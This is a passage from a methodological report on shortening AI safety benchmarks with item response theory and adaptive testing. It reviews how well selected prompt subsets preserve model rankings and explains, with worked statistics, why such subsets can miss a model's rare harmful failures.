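At equal discrimination, an item that the model passes with a probability of 0.99 provides about 1/25 as much information as an item that it passes half the time. With discrimination a = 1, reducing the standard error to 0.2 takes 100 items at 0.5 or about 2,500 items at 0.99. Information is proportional to the square of discrimination, so an item at 0.99 would need about five times the discrimination to be as informative as an item at 0.5.

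### Building a fixed subset

A fixed subset has to work for models of different abilities. Spagliardi and colleagues tested three ways of building one. The simplest adds up each item's information over all the earlier models and keeps the k items with the highest totals, but it can keep choosing items that are informative about the same group of models.

Their marginal method builds the subset one item at a time, each time adding the item that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors. Suppose the subset so far provides 5 units of information about an ordinary model and 0.1 about a very safe one. Item X would add 0.25 for the ordinary model, and item Y would add 0.1 for the safe one. Selecting by total information would pick X. But X would only lower the ordinary model's standard error from 0.45 to 0.44, while Y would lower the safe model's from 3.2 to 2.2, so the marginal method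 chooses Y.

A further variant sorts the prompts into four equal groups by difficulty and takes one from each group in turn, so about 25 prompts in a subset of 100 come from the easiest quarter of the benchmark. It is the only one of the three methods that reserves places for easy prompts, but within that quarter it still takes the prompts that best separate the earlier models.

### The adaptive loop

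Adaptive testing chooses different items for each model. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted the procedure from educational testing, and both safety studies use a version of it. The program works in a loop:

1. It sets the new model's ability to a starting value, usually 0.
2. It finds the unused item with the most information at the current ability estimate.
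3. It runs that item on the model and records whether the response is safe.
4. It re-estimates the ability from all the responses so far and goes back to step 2, until it has used up its budget of items.

Suppose a pool has items of every difficulty, all with a discrimination of 2, and the first item given has a difficulty of 0. After a safe response, the estimate rises to 0.52, so the next item has that difficulty. A second safe response raises the estimate to 0.91, and a third raises it to 1.23. If the third response is unsafe instead, the estimate falls to 0.62 and the next item is easier.

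The adaptive loop can also stop once the standard error is small enough. When Hofmann and colleagues tested checkpoints of one model this way, they needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. Adaptive testing takes longer to run than a fixed subset of the same size because the program must wait for each response before choosing the next item.

The adaptive loop seldom chooses items with low discrimination because they usually provide too little information. On MMLU, this kept out questions with wrong answer keys, which is useful for an ability test. A random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01. On a safety benchmark, a correctly labelled prompt may also have low discrimination because safe models fail it about as often as unsafe models do. The loop will usually skip that prompt too.

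### Keeping items of middling difficulty

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) uses a simpler rule that needs no IRT fit, keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier systems passed. Agents here are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The rule follows from the same formula. If all tasks have equal discrimination, information peaks at a pass rate of 50% and falls to half its maximum at about 15% and 85%. The narrower 30% to 70% band is a practical choice, intended to cut a benchmark roughly in half.

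On seven agent benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and kept the rankings largely intact. Ndzomga advises evaluators to report the shortened test's rankings rather than its raw scores, and to avoid the method for claims about absolute performance. The method also fails when few tasks fall within the band, as on an eighth benchmark that had only four such tasks.

*Evaluating More with Less* (2026) turns the rule into a ranking that works for a budget of any size, starting with the tasks whose pass rates are closest to 50%. One of the selection methods that Spagliardi and colleagues tried, a simplified form of DISCO, produces the same order because it ranks items by how evenly the earlier models split between safe and unsafe responses.

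In a safety evaluation, the 30–70% band would discard prompts that many people would consider dangerous. With 82 earlier models, it would drop every prompt that fewer than 25 of them failed. For example, it would drop a request for weapons instructions as too easy even if 20 of the 82 models had fulfilled it.

### Which failures these methods favour

For a very safe model, choosing informative prompts is also a way to look for failures. Suppose the model's ability is 4 and every item has a discrimination of 1.5. The predicted failure probability is 4.7% for a hard prompt with a difficulty of 2 and 0.06% for an easy prompt with a difficulty of −1. The hard prompt carries about 80 times as much information. As long as the model's ability is above every item's difficulty and all items have equal discrimination, the most informative prompt is the one with the highest predicted failure probability.

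Adaptive testing can therefore find more failures than random sampling when those failures follow the shared order of difficulty. If the ten prompts that model B fails are among the 100 that earlier models failed most often, an adaptive test of 100 prompts should include most or all of them. A random sample of the same size would miss all ten about 35% of the time.

The comparison reverses if nearly every earlier model passed those ten prompts. The random sample still has a 65% chance of including at least one of them, because random selection doesn't depend on earlier models' results. The adaptive test would probably include none of them among its 100 prompts. Allowing more prompts would help only once the test had used up the more informative ones.

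The program is unlikely to choose a prompt that only two of 82 models failed. If those were the two least safe models, the fitted difficulty is very low, and the predicted chance that a safe model fails is close to zero. If the two had nothing in common, the fitted discrimination is low. With a discrimination of 0.3 and a 98% chance of a safe response, the prompt carries about 1/140 of the information of a prompt with a discrimination of 1 and a 50% chance.

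An item with low discrimination can still be selected. When a model's ability is 4 above the difficulty of two items, the one with a discrimination of 0.6 carries about 20 times as much information as the one with a discrimination of 2. The fitted item-response model predicts an 8% chance of an unsafe response on the first item and 0.03% on the second. But the first prediction is that high only because a fair number of earlier models failed the item, so low discrimination doesn't help select prompts that almost every model passed.

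Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also use IRT to flag models that fail easy items while passing hard ones. This check needs responses to easy items, so it has little data when a test skips them.

### Removing items on which every model agreed

Before any of these methods start, both safety studies discard prompts that produced the same result from every earlier model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 3.6% of their pool by discarding these prompts and unanswered ones.

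There is a good statistical reason to remove prompts that every model responded to safely. The two-parameter item-response model fits better and better as such a prompt's difficulty falls towards minus infinity, so the data cannot determine that difficulty. A prior would produce a finite estimate, but it would reflect the prior more than the prompt. Removing these prompts also leaves the ranking of the earlier models unchanged.

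Spagliardi and colleagues remove prompts whose results have a variance of 0.01 or less. If a share p of the models passed a prompt, the variance is p(1 − p). If one of 82 models failed it, the variance is 81/82 × 1/82, or 0.012, just above the cutoff. If one of 29 failed it, the variance is 0.033. With 82 or 29 models, the cutoff therefore removes only prompts that all models passed or all models failed. With 99 or more models, it would also remove every prompt that exactly one model failed.

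Discarding prompts limits the search for new failures, since no subset of the remaining pool can include them. The discarded prompts include those that every earlier model failed, which a new model seems most likely to fail as well. Hofmann and colleagues report that if such prompts stay in, they all receive the same maximum difficulty. A model stronger than any earlier one soon reaches them, but the program can't rank them by difficulty.

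The number of prompts discarded depends on the earlier models. If each model independently had a 1% chance of failing a certain prompt, all 29 models in a small study would pass it 75% of the time, compared with 44% for 82 models and 15% for 192. The models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested ranged from one billion to about a trillion parameters, and this variety probably helped keep unanimous results rare. A developer who used only a few recent, well-behaved models would probably have to discard a larger share of the benchmark.

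## How well do these methods work on safety benchmarks?

Two 2026 studies tested these methods on safety benchmarks. Both found that a few dozen well-chosen prompts, and sometimes ten or fewer, can rank models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark. The advantage over random selection is largest for very short tests, and on several benchmarks it disappears by about 50 prompts. Neither study measured how often a short test misses a failure.

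### Ranking ten held-out models

Spagliardi and colleagues used six benchmarks. For four of them, they took existing results for 77 to 82 models from HELM Safety, a public collection of evaluations hosted by Stanford University. They ran 29 models themselves on the other two, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio, which are both multiple-choice. The WMDP-Bio questions cover biology that could help someone make a weapon, so a wrong answer counts as safe.

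They set aside ten models at random and used the rest to fit the item-response model and choose prompts. They then ranked the ten using only their existing responses to the chosen prompts, and compared this ranking with the one by full-benchmark score. They repeated this for 70 to 100 random splits and averaged the rank correlations. The table gives the results for the smallest subset they tried on which adaptive testing reached a correlation of 0.90. Adaptive testing never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so that row gives the results for the subset size at which they stopped.

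| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Prompts run | Adaptive | Fixed subset (marginal method) | Anchor points | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
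| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

On AIR-Bench, using six prompts is a saving of 99.9%, and a fixed subset of about 11 prompts performed equally well. Spagliardi and colleagues report smaller savings in the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference: 99.7% for adaptive testing (about 17 prompts) and 99.0% for a fixed subset (about 57 prompts).

Random selection soon catches up on this benchmark, reaching 0.93 with 38 prompts, compared with 0.94 for adaptive testing. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that AIR-Bench has only a few highly discriminating prompts, which the adaptive test uses up quickly. Models also seem easy to rank on this benchmark, since 38 random prompts out of 5,694 are enough. However, a sample that small would usually miss rare failures. If a model failed on 1% of the prompts, a random sample of 38 would include none of those failures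 68% of the time.

Anthropic Red Team, a set of hostile conversations written by people, is harder to compress because most models do very well on it. Of the 77 models, 67 scored above 95%. One model at the bottom of this group failed 43 of the 1,000 prompts, while one at the top failed a single prompt. On 51 random prompts, the weaker model would fail about two on average and none 10% of the time, so many models in the group would tie. Adaptive testing does better by choosing prompts that good models sometimes fail, and it kept a small lead up to 260 prompts. This is probably the study's best evidence for choosing prompts carefully. On average, about nine of the ten held-out models came from the group above 95%, and 51 prompts still ranked the ten at 0.91.

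### Where random selection did as well or better

On HarmBench, 17 random prompts gave 0.92, slightly more than the adaptive test. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed HarmBench results for 81 models from HELM Safety and found that closed models passed 78% of the prompts on average and open ones 51%. With gaps that large, almost any 17 prompts would give roughly the right order. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest instead that the models vary little on this benchmark, but that should make them harder to rank.

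Adaptive testing fails most clearly on SafetyBench. Random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 prompts, while adaptive testing was still at 0.82 after more than 3,000. Adaptive testing did better only with very few prompts, for example 0.71 against 0.46 with 19 prompts.

A likely reason is the small number of earlier models. With ten of the 29 models held out, only 19 remained to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of each of 11,435 items. Some items will look highly discriminating by chance, and an adaptive test selects those items. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. It found that the fitting methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there are few models or when abilities are far from normally distributed. The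 methods it tested included variational inference, which Spagliardi and colleagues used. WMDP-Bio also had only 19 models for fitting, though adaptive testing worked somewhat better there.

Spagliardi and colleagues propose predicting when adaptive testing will help by checking how much discrimination varies across items. If a few items discriminate far better than the rest, choosing them should improve the results. The rule fits AIR-Bench, but SafetyBench has almost the same variation, and random selection did better there at larger sizes. SimpleSafetyTests has the least variation of the six benchmarks, yet adaptive testing had one of its largest advantages over random selection there. An evaluator would therefore have to try the method on each benchmark before relying on it. Ling and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the wider literature, finding no compression ratio that is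 safe for every benchmark.

### Estimating scores on eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from 192 models on eight benchmarks. Five of these test whether a model refuses harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true, and Health-ORSC covers health requests whose harm depends on context.

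In each of 20 random splits, the researchers used three quarters of the models to fit the item-response model and choose prompts, then tested the result on the rest. An adaptive test favours prompts with uncertain outcomes, so a model's pass rate on it is a poor estimate of its full-benchmark score. The researchers therefore used results from the first group of models to fit a curve that converts performance on the short test into a full score. They did the same for random subsets, so any remaining difference between adaptive and random selection comes from the choice of prompts.

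On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, score estimates from about ten adaptively chosen prompts had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random prompts, and the resulting model rankings had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full-benchmark rankings. With 25 prompts, the error was only 4% to 21% lower. With 50 prompts, random selection matched or beat adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks.

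Adaptive testing kept its lead over random selection for longer on a combined score for all eight benchmarks. It reached 0.92 on model ranking with 25 prompts, while random selection needed about 75 to 100. Random selection therefore provides nearly all of the saving from the full 5,067 prompts, and adaptive testing saves about 50 to 75 more.

### Several kinds of safety

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to each of the eight benchmarks separately, which gave every tested model one ability score per benchmark. They then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying traits that could account for the correlations between these scores. One trait explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

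A single safety score can mislead because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, and both correlate negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. These results partly cancel out in a plain average of the eight benchmarks, and a random sample of 25 prompts recovered the ranking on that average at only 0.65. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scale before averaging raised the figure to 0.82, a bigger gain than any method of choosing prompts had produced.

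The researchers consider it well established that there are at least two traits, but are less sure of the third. The grouping also matches how the benchmarks are scored, so some of the pattern could come from the scoring methods. The four benchmarks in the refusal group all use language models as judges. The two in the contextual-harm group, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones that search for matching text, and the two in the truthfulness group use smaller specialised models.

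Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built a fixed 25-prompt test for each trait and compared it with 25 random prompts.

| Trait | Score error, chosen prompts | Score error, random prompts | Rank correlation, chosen prompts | Rank correlation, random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

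These errors make sense as fractions of the full score, so 0.047 would be about 4.7 percentage points. In a post about the study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe them as about 5% of a standard deviation, but that can't be right, because errors that small would leave the rankings almost perfect.

The truthfulness test has the smallest score error but ranks the models least accurately. This can happen when models' true scores are close together, because even a small error can then change their order.

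An error of four to seven points is also large for an auditor. With an estimate that is typically off by 4.7 points, an auditor could not tell the 1% harm rate of models A and B from a rate of 5%. The typical error may be smaller for models near the top of the scale, but the study reports only averages over all the held-out models.

Stewart and colleagues found that even a single benchmark can mix several traits. They hid a fifth of the individual HarmBench responses and tried to predict them from the rest. The two-parameter model with one ability typically gave the true outcome a probability of about 63%, while a more flexible model with one ability reached 72%. Giving the two-parameter model separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text raised its figure to 77%.

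Copyright prompts account for much of the difference. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorized the text in training, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse. When the copyright prompts were removed, splitting the rest into two groups improved the prediction only from about 75% to 76%. Without them, HarmBench therefore seems to measure something fairly close to a single trait, at least for the models in this collection.

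Spagliardi and colleagues list the single-trait assumption as a limitation, noting that a model may reliably refuse direct requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. They still found the assumption reasonable for the benchmarks they studied, partly because their fitted model closely reproduced the share of models that passed each prompt. That is a weak test, because the fitted model can get a prompt's pass rate right and still be wrong about which models fail it.

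### The case for short tests

The main benefit of a short test is that developers can run it often. The three fixed tests total 75 prompts, so a developer could run them on about 68 checkpoints with the same number of prompts as one full run of the suite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest using such tests to compare training methods and to check a model after fine-tuning, a change to its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives), or quantization, which compresses a model to make it cheaper to run. Small laboratories and outside auditors could also afford to test more models.

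Frequent short tests should be good at catching broad changes. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's harm rate from 1% to 10% across all request types. The chance of seeing no failures on 75 random prompts drops from 47% to less than 0.1%. A developer who tested every checkpoint would notice the problem almost at once, rather than waiting for a full evaluation before release and possibly building on the damaged model for weeks.

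Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also checked whether a 40-prompt test could distinguish two models on at least one of the eight benchmarks. It could for 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs they compared. But of the 41 pairs it could not separate, 24 were different versions or sizes of a model from the same company. Successive checkpoints of a model are probably at least as similar, so the 99.5% figure is likely too optimistic for comparing checkpoints.

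Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that estimated abilities show differences between top-scoring models that raw scores don't show. On Anthropic Red Team, the 67 models that scored above 95% had estimated abilities from 1.19 to 6.06. These estimates used all 1,000 prompts, so they are more an argument for item response theory than for short tests.

Much of the added separation also comes from the change of scale. Scores of 95.7% and 99.9% correspond to 43 failures and one failure, although the percentages look close. Converting the two scores to log-odds, without an item-response model, puts them 3.8 units apart, compared with almost five on the ability scale.

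Evaluators can run fewer items only after someone has estimated the item parameters. This required running every model on the full suite, which took up to a million responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their parameters, so other evaluators can reuse them. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend the approach for benchmarks that people will run repeatedly on many models. They suggest running all the items for a single evaluation or a small benchmark.

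### What the studies did not test

Both studies tested their rankings on models left out when choosing the prompts, and one also tested its estimated scores this way. The left-out models were picked at random from the full pool, so close relatives usually remained among the models used to choose the prompts. For example, the larger study's pool includes 36 Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a typical split would use about 27 of them to choose prompts and the other nine to test the result. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the same prompts may not remain informative for future models.

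Neither study reports a miss probability or what Liu and colleagues call weakness recovery, which is how many of a model's worst categories the short test identifies. The short test could rank Model B correctly without including any of the ten prompts that model fails.

Both research teams could check this without collecting new responses, because their response matrices already record every prompt that each model failed. For each held-out model with only a few failures, they could count how often the chosen subset included at least one of those failures, and compare the result with random subsets of the same size.

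Both studies are also limited because they reduce every response to pass or fail. For the four benchmarks from HELM Safety, Spagliardi and colleagues counted a response as safe only if the judge gave it the highest safety rating, so a slightly evasive answer and a complete set of weapons instructions both count as failures. They chose pass-or-fail scoring because some of the benchmarks have only two outcomes and the two-parameter model is easier to fit, but they acknowledge that it discards information about severity. They also left out non-English prompts and tested only single exchanges, not agents.

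A short test also has the same gaps as the full benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues state that reproducing a benchmark with fewer items doesn't show that the benchmark predicts how safely a model will behave in use.

One later study, *MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026), does test how well subsets of a benchmark detect high-risk models. The full benchmark tests agents that keep a memory between sessions. It has 120 scripted episodes, 24 for each of five risks, such as acting on outdated information or revealing one user's information to another. The researchers ran five small models, labelled the two with the lowest overall scores "high-risk", and checked how well subsets of 24 episodes identified those two.

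Choosing episodes by clustering gave a rank correlation of 0.96 but identified only half of the high-risk models. This can happen because, with five models, a tie between third and fourth place lowers the correlation only to 0.97 but leaves one high-risk model unidentified. Random subsets had a much lower rank correlation, 0.73, but identified 60% of the high-risk models on average. The researchers' method had a correlation of 0.975 and identified both high-risk models, but they had designed it to maximize these measures on the same five models.

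The evidence is thin, since there were only two high-risk models to find, and "high-risk" meant a low overall score rather than a particular dangerous failure. In a more revealing test from the same study, the researchers left out the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and chose 24 episodes using the other four. Twenty of these episodes tested conflicting information in memory, and the other four risks had one episode each. The left-out model scored 81% on this subset and 78% on the full benchmark. Its worst weakness was leaking information between users. It failed 23 of the 24 episodes for that risk in the full benchmark, but the subset included only one of the 24.

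## Why can a subset preserve the ranking of models and still miss failures?

A model's rank depends only on how many prompts it failed, so a subset can put models in the right order without including the prompts that one of them fails. A subset can also meet the usual threshold for rank correlation while being badly wrong about a single model.

### How much disorder a high correlation allows

With ten models, swapping two adjacent models leaves Spearman's ρ at 0.988. If one model moves three places, the three models it passes each shift by one. The sum of squared rank differences is then 9 + 3 = 12, and ρ is 0.927. If the model moves four places, ρ is 0.879, below the usual threshold of 0.90.

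With more models, the same mistake costs less. If a subset moves the least safe of n models from last place to first and gets the order of the others right, Spearman's formula simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6/(n + 1)

With 59 models this is exactly 0.90, and with more it is higher.

| Mistake in the subset's ranking | Spearman, 10 models | Kendall, 10 models | Spearman, 100 models | Kendall, 100 models |
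|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours swap | 0.988 | 0.956 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| One model moves three places | 0.927 | 0.867 | over 0.999 | 0.999 |
| One model moves five places | 0.818 | 0.778 | over 0.999 | 0.998 |
| The last model moves to first | 0.455 | 0.600 | 0.941 | 0.960 |

Kendall's coefficient is no stricter here. With 100 models, moving the last one to first reverses 99 of the 4,950 pairs, or 2%.

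Such a mistake would be obvious in any one of Spagliardi and colleagues' splits, which hold out ten models each, but averaging over the splits could hide it. On AIR-Bench, each of the 82 models is held out in about 12% of splits. If the least safe model were ranked safest every time it was held out, and all the other models were in the correct order, the average correlation would still be 0.93.

*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) adds a measure called rank stability, the share of models that stay within a set number of places of their true rank. This is easier to interpret than a correlation, but it still summarizes the whole group. In the example with 100 models, 99 stay within one place, so rank stability is 99%. Reporting the largest change in rank would reveal the error in the remaining model's rank.

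### Losing a model's failures without losing its place

Suppose ten models are tested on 1,000 prompts, and model B is the fourth safest. It fails ten prompts, all in one category. The three safer models each fail between one and nine prompts, and the other six each fail at least 20. A subset of the prompts gives the correct harm rates for the other nine models but contains none of the ten prompts that B fails. B then appears to have no failures and ranks first. The Spearman correlation between the full and subset rankings is still 0.927, so the subset passes validation.

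If B were already the safest of the ten models, it would stay in first place and the correlation would be 1. Checking the estimated scores would hardly help, because B's harm rate is off by one percentage point and the others are exact, so the average error is 0.1 points.

The rank correlation does fall noticeably if the subset misses enough failures to move the model past several others. If five safer models ranked above B instead of three, missing B's failures would lower the correlation to 0.82. Whether the correlation reveals the missed failures therefore depends on how many other models score between B's true result and a perfect one, which has little to do with how dangerous B's failures are.

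Comparing rankings won't show when a subset misses failures that all the models share. If every model fails the same 50 prompts and the subset omits them, each model's measured harm rate is too low, but the order stays the same.

Some evidence suggests that model rankings stabilize at smaller sample sizes than measures that depend on rare cases. *CompanionBench* (2026), which tests chatbots that act as emotional companions, repeatedly drew smaller samples from 496 English conversations. With 200 conversations, the average rank correlation with the full set was 0.987, and the lowest in 100 draws was 0.969. Another measure, which depends on a few conversations with unusually deep disclosure, was unstable until the sample reached 300 or more. It has the same statistical problem as a harm rate that depends on a few failures, although it isn't a harm rate itself.

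An overall ranking can also hide large differences between areas. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the model GLM-5.2 came ninth out of ten on the pooled measures of beneficial behaviour but first on support for creativity. A subset could reproduce its ninth place without revealing that strength, and could likewise miss a weakness in a model that ranks near the top.

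### Widely spaced models are easy to rank

A high correlation may mean that the subset is accurate, or that the models are so different that even a rough estimate puts them in order. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZipBench*, show how the two are related. They built compact versions of more than 100 benchmarks, with an average Spearman correlation of about 0.98, and proved a lower bound on the expected correlation. Apart from a term that shrinks as the number of models grows, it is

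1 − 96c²δ²

Here δ is the largest error in any model's estimated score, and c measures how tightly the models' true scores cluster. Scores range from 0 to 1. c is 1 if the true scores are spread evenly over that whole range, and at least 10 if they all fall within a tenth of it.

An error of up to 3.2 percentage points still guarantees a correlation of 0.90 when scores are evenly spread, but the limit falls to 0.32 points when all scores lie within a ten-point band. On Anthropic Red Team, where 67 of 77 models score above 95%, c is at least 17, so the permitted error is below 0.2 points. A ranking may survive larger errors, because the formula only gives an error small enough to guarantee the correlation. The assumption that scores are well spread is much less safe on a safety benchmark where most models score near the maximum, though Huang and colleagues consider it mild because mainstream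 models differ widely in ability.

Correlations can be lower when models' scores are close together. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared models' results on various benchmarks with their later performance as reward models, which score other models' responses. Correlations were relatively low in one category where every model scored between 90% and 95%, which the paper attributes to the small differences between the models.

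The choice of models can reverse the sign of a correlation. *BenchScope* (2026) compared model rankings on a mathematics test and a test of reasoning about stories. The correlation was about +0.5 across 4,576 models but −0.635 in a selected group of 188, largely because of the mix of model sizes. These were two separate benchmarks rather than a subset and its source, but the choice of models matters in both cases. A developer cannot infer from a correlation of 0.95 across models of all sizes how well the same subset would rank five checkpoints of one model.

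### The smallest difference a short test can detect

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, replaced the single correlation with a measure that accounts for the gaps between models' scores. They grouped every pair of test models by the gap between their scores on the full benchmark, then counted how often the subset ordered the pairs in each group correctly. The minimum detectable ability difference is the smallest gap at which the subset is right at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

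One study compared two kinds of random sampling with four other methods of selecting items, including anchor points and tinyBenchmarks. It used existing results from 366 models on MMLU and 470 models on three other benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Each of its 50 trials randomly divided the models into one group for choosing items and another for testing the choice.

With ten items, no method could consistently rank models less than 3.5 percentage points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When models were 2 points apart, no method ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time. Anchor points did best at this size. On MMLU, the minimum detectable difference with ten items was 12.5 points for tinyBenchmarks and 20 for random sampling.

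Ranking models that were 2 points apart often took about 250 items, and at that size random sampling was competitive with the other methods. Anchor points did worst with 1,000 items. Yauney and colleagues suspect the method's clusters had become too uneven. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the clusters contained a single item, and the largest tenth contained half the benchmark.

Their results also show how much a correlation depends on the spacing between models' scores. With ten anchor points, Kendall's coefficient was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, but only 0.43 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Yet the minimum detectable difference was about 6 points on both. The coefficient was probably lower on GPQA because the models' scores ran only from 21% to 45%, compared with 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard, so far more pairs were too close to separate.

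Developers often compare models that are closer still. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, 51% of the pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method had a minimum detectable difference of at least 5 points, so it was unlikely to separate these pairs reliably. The top model was easier to place because it differed from two-thirds of the other models by more than 5 points, compared with only a third for a model in the middle. Ling and colleagues recommend in their survey that evaluators leave a comparison unresolved when the chosen items cannot reliably separate two models.

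The exact figures don't apply to safety benchmarks. Scores on MMLU-Pro ranged from 10% to 59%, whereas many models pass nearly all of a safety benchmark. If two models have harm rates of 1% and 4.5%, a gap of 3.5 points, and each is tested on its own ten random prompts, the less safe one has more failures only 34% of the time. They tie 60% of the time, usually because neither fails. With 100 prompts each, the less safe model has more failures 91% of the time. Anyone with a safety benchmark's response matrix could use the same method to calculate the minimum detectable difference. But this would only measure how well a subset preserves the order of models, and a subset could do well on it while omitting a whole category of harm.

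### Most subsets err little and a few err a lot

Published results are usually averages over many subsets or splits, but an evaluator uses one subset, often for months. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured the absolute error in the estimated score for each random subset, averaged over all models. Most subsets had a small average error, but a few had a much larger one.

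The cause is that models tend to fail the same items. If a subset happens to contain too many easy items, every model's score comes out too high, and averaging over more models doesn't cancel the error. The shift that all the models share has a standard deviation of

s = fσ√(r + (1 − r)/M), with f = √((N − k)/(k(N − 1)))

where k is the number of items drawn from a benchmark of N, M is the number of models, σ is the standard deviation of one model's results across items, and r is the average correlation between two models' results. As M grows, s approaches fσ√r instead of zero.

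Suppose an evaluator draws 100 of 1,000 items and tests many models that each pass about half the items, so σ is 0.5. The error averaged over all subsets is 3.8 percentage points, whatever the value of r. If the models' results are unrelated, almost every subset has an error close to 3.8 points. If r is 0.4, the most common error is only about 2.9 points, but nearly 5% of subsets, possibly more, have an error above 6 points. The average error therefore doesn't show how likely a subset is to have a large error.

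If every score is 6 points too high, the order of the models is unchanged, so rank correlation doesn't reveal the error. The researchers focused on score errors because the leading methods all had high rank correlations.

Their remedy, BestRand, draws 128 random candidate subsets and keeps the one on which five inexpensive models score closest to their average scores on a larger pool. Across 70 benchmarks, this halved the risk of a large error compared with random sampling and two clustering methods. An error counted as large if it exceeded the average random subset's error or fell in the range of the worst 30%.

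Nearly all of these benchmarks test abilities, although the set includes TruthfulQA and a cybersecurity benchmark. Shared errors should also be a problem in safety evaluations where models fail the same prompts. BestRand may help less with rare failures because it matches average scores. If the five models almost never fail, a subset with no weapons prompts could match their averages as well as any other subset.

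Even when only one model is evaluated, random subsets can have a small average error and still often miss a rare failure. In the running example, subsets of 100 random prompts estimate model B's harm rate with an average error of about 0.7 percentage points, yet 35% of them contain none of B's failures.

### When rare failures decide the ranking

One reasonable objection is that a subset that preserves the ranking of models on a saturated benchmark must contain some information about the few failures that remain. Almost every model passes almost every prompt on such a benchmark, so only those failures separate the models.

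Adaptive testing on Anthropic Red Team supports this, because a test of 51 prompts could not have ranked such closely spaced models so well without some information about which ones fail more often.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows that differences between models can persist at very low failure rates. The researchers generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers, and gave them to three small models. On one problem, each model's majority answer from 16 attempts was right more than 99.9% of the time. The failure rates were 0.0254%, 0.0328% and 0.0614%, so the ranking on that problem depended entirely on rare failures, and the worst model failed 2.4 times as often as the best.

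But those estimates came from a million sampled problems. On 100 random versions, the best and worst models would both get a perfect score 92% of the time. Failure rates on safety benchmarks can be similarly low. Kim and colleagues cite OpenAI's internal safety tests, on which GPT-5.2 Thinking had a violation rate of 0.0559%. A model with that rate would complete 1,000 random prompts without a violation 57% of the time. So the objection is strongest where models fail a few per cent of the prompts, and a short random test of much safer models will mostly produce ties.

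A subset can also rank models correctly without containing the rare failures that separate them. If models that fail certain common prompts also tend to fail certain rare ones, the common prompts are enough to establish the order. But an evaluator who runs only the common prompts never sees the rare failures.

For the safest models, finding a failure can make the ranking worse. Suppose model X fails one of 1,000 prompts and model Y fails five others. If a random subset of 50 prompts includes the one X fails, Y has no failures on the subset 78% of the time and wrongly ranks as safer. If the subset omits that prompt, the two models tie 77% of the time and rank correctly the other 23%. Searching for the subset with the highest rank correlation therefore favors leaving out the one prompt that X fails.

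Some methods estimate the full score from the subset, and their estimates can be least accurate for the weakest and strongest models. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found that their method tended to overestimate the weakest models and underestimate the strongest. These errors pull the scores closer together but can leave the ranking unchanged. The paper advises against using such subsets for models much better or worse than those used to choose the items, because a very strong model may pass every chosen item.

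Even where the objection holds, it concerns how many failures occur and doesn't establish which prompts cause them. Models A and B tie in the full ranking even though their failures are very different.

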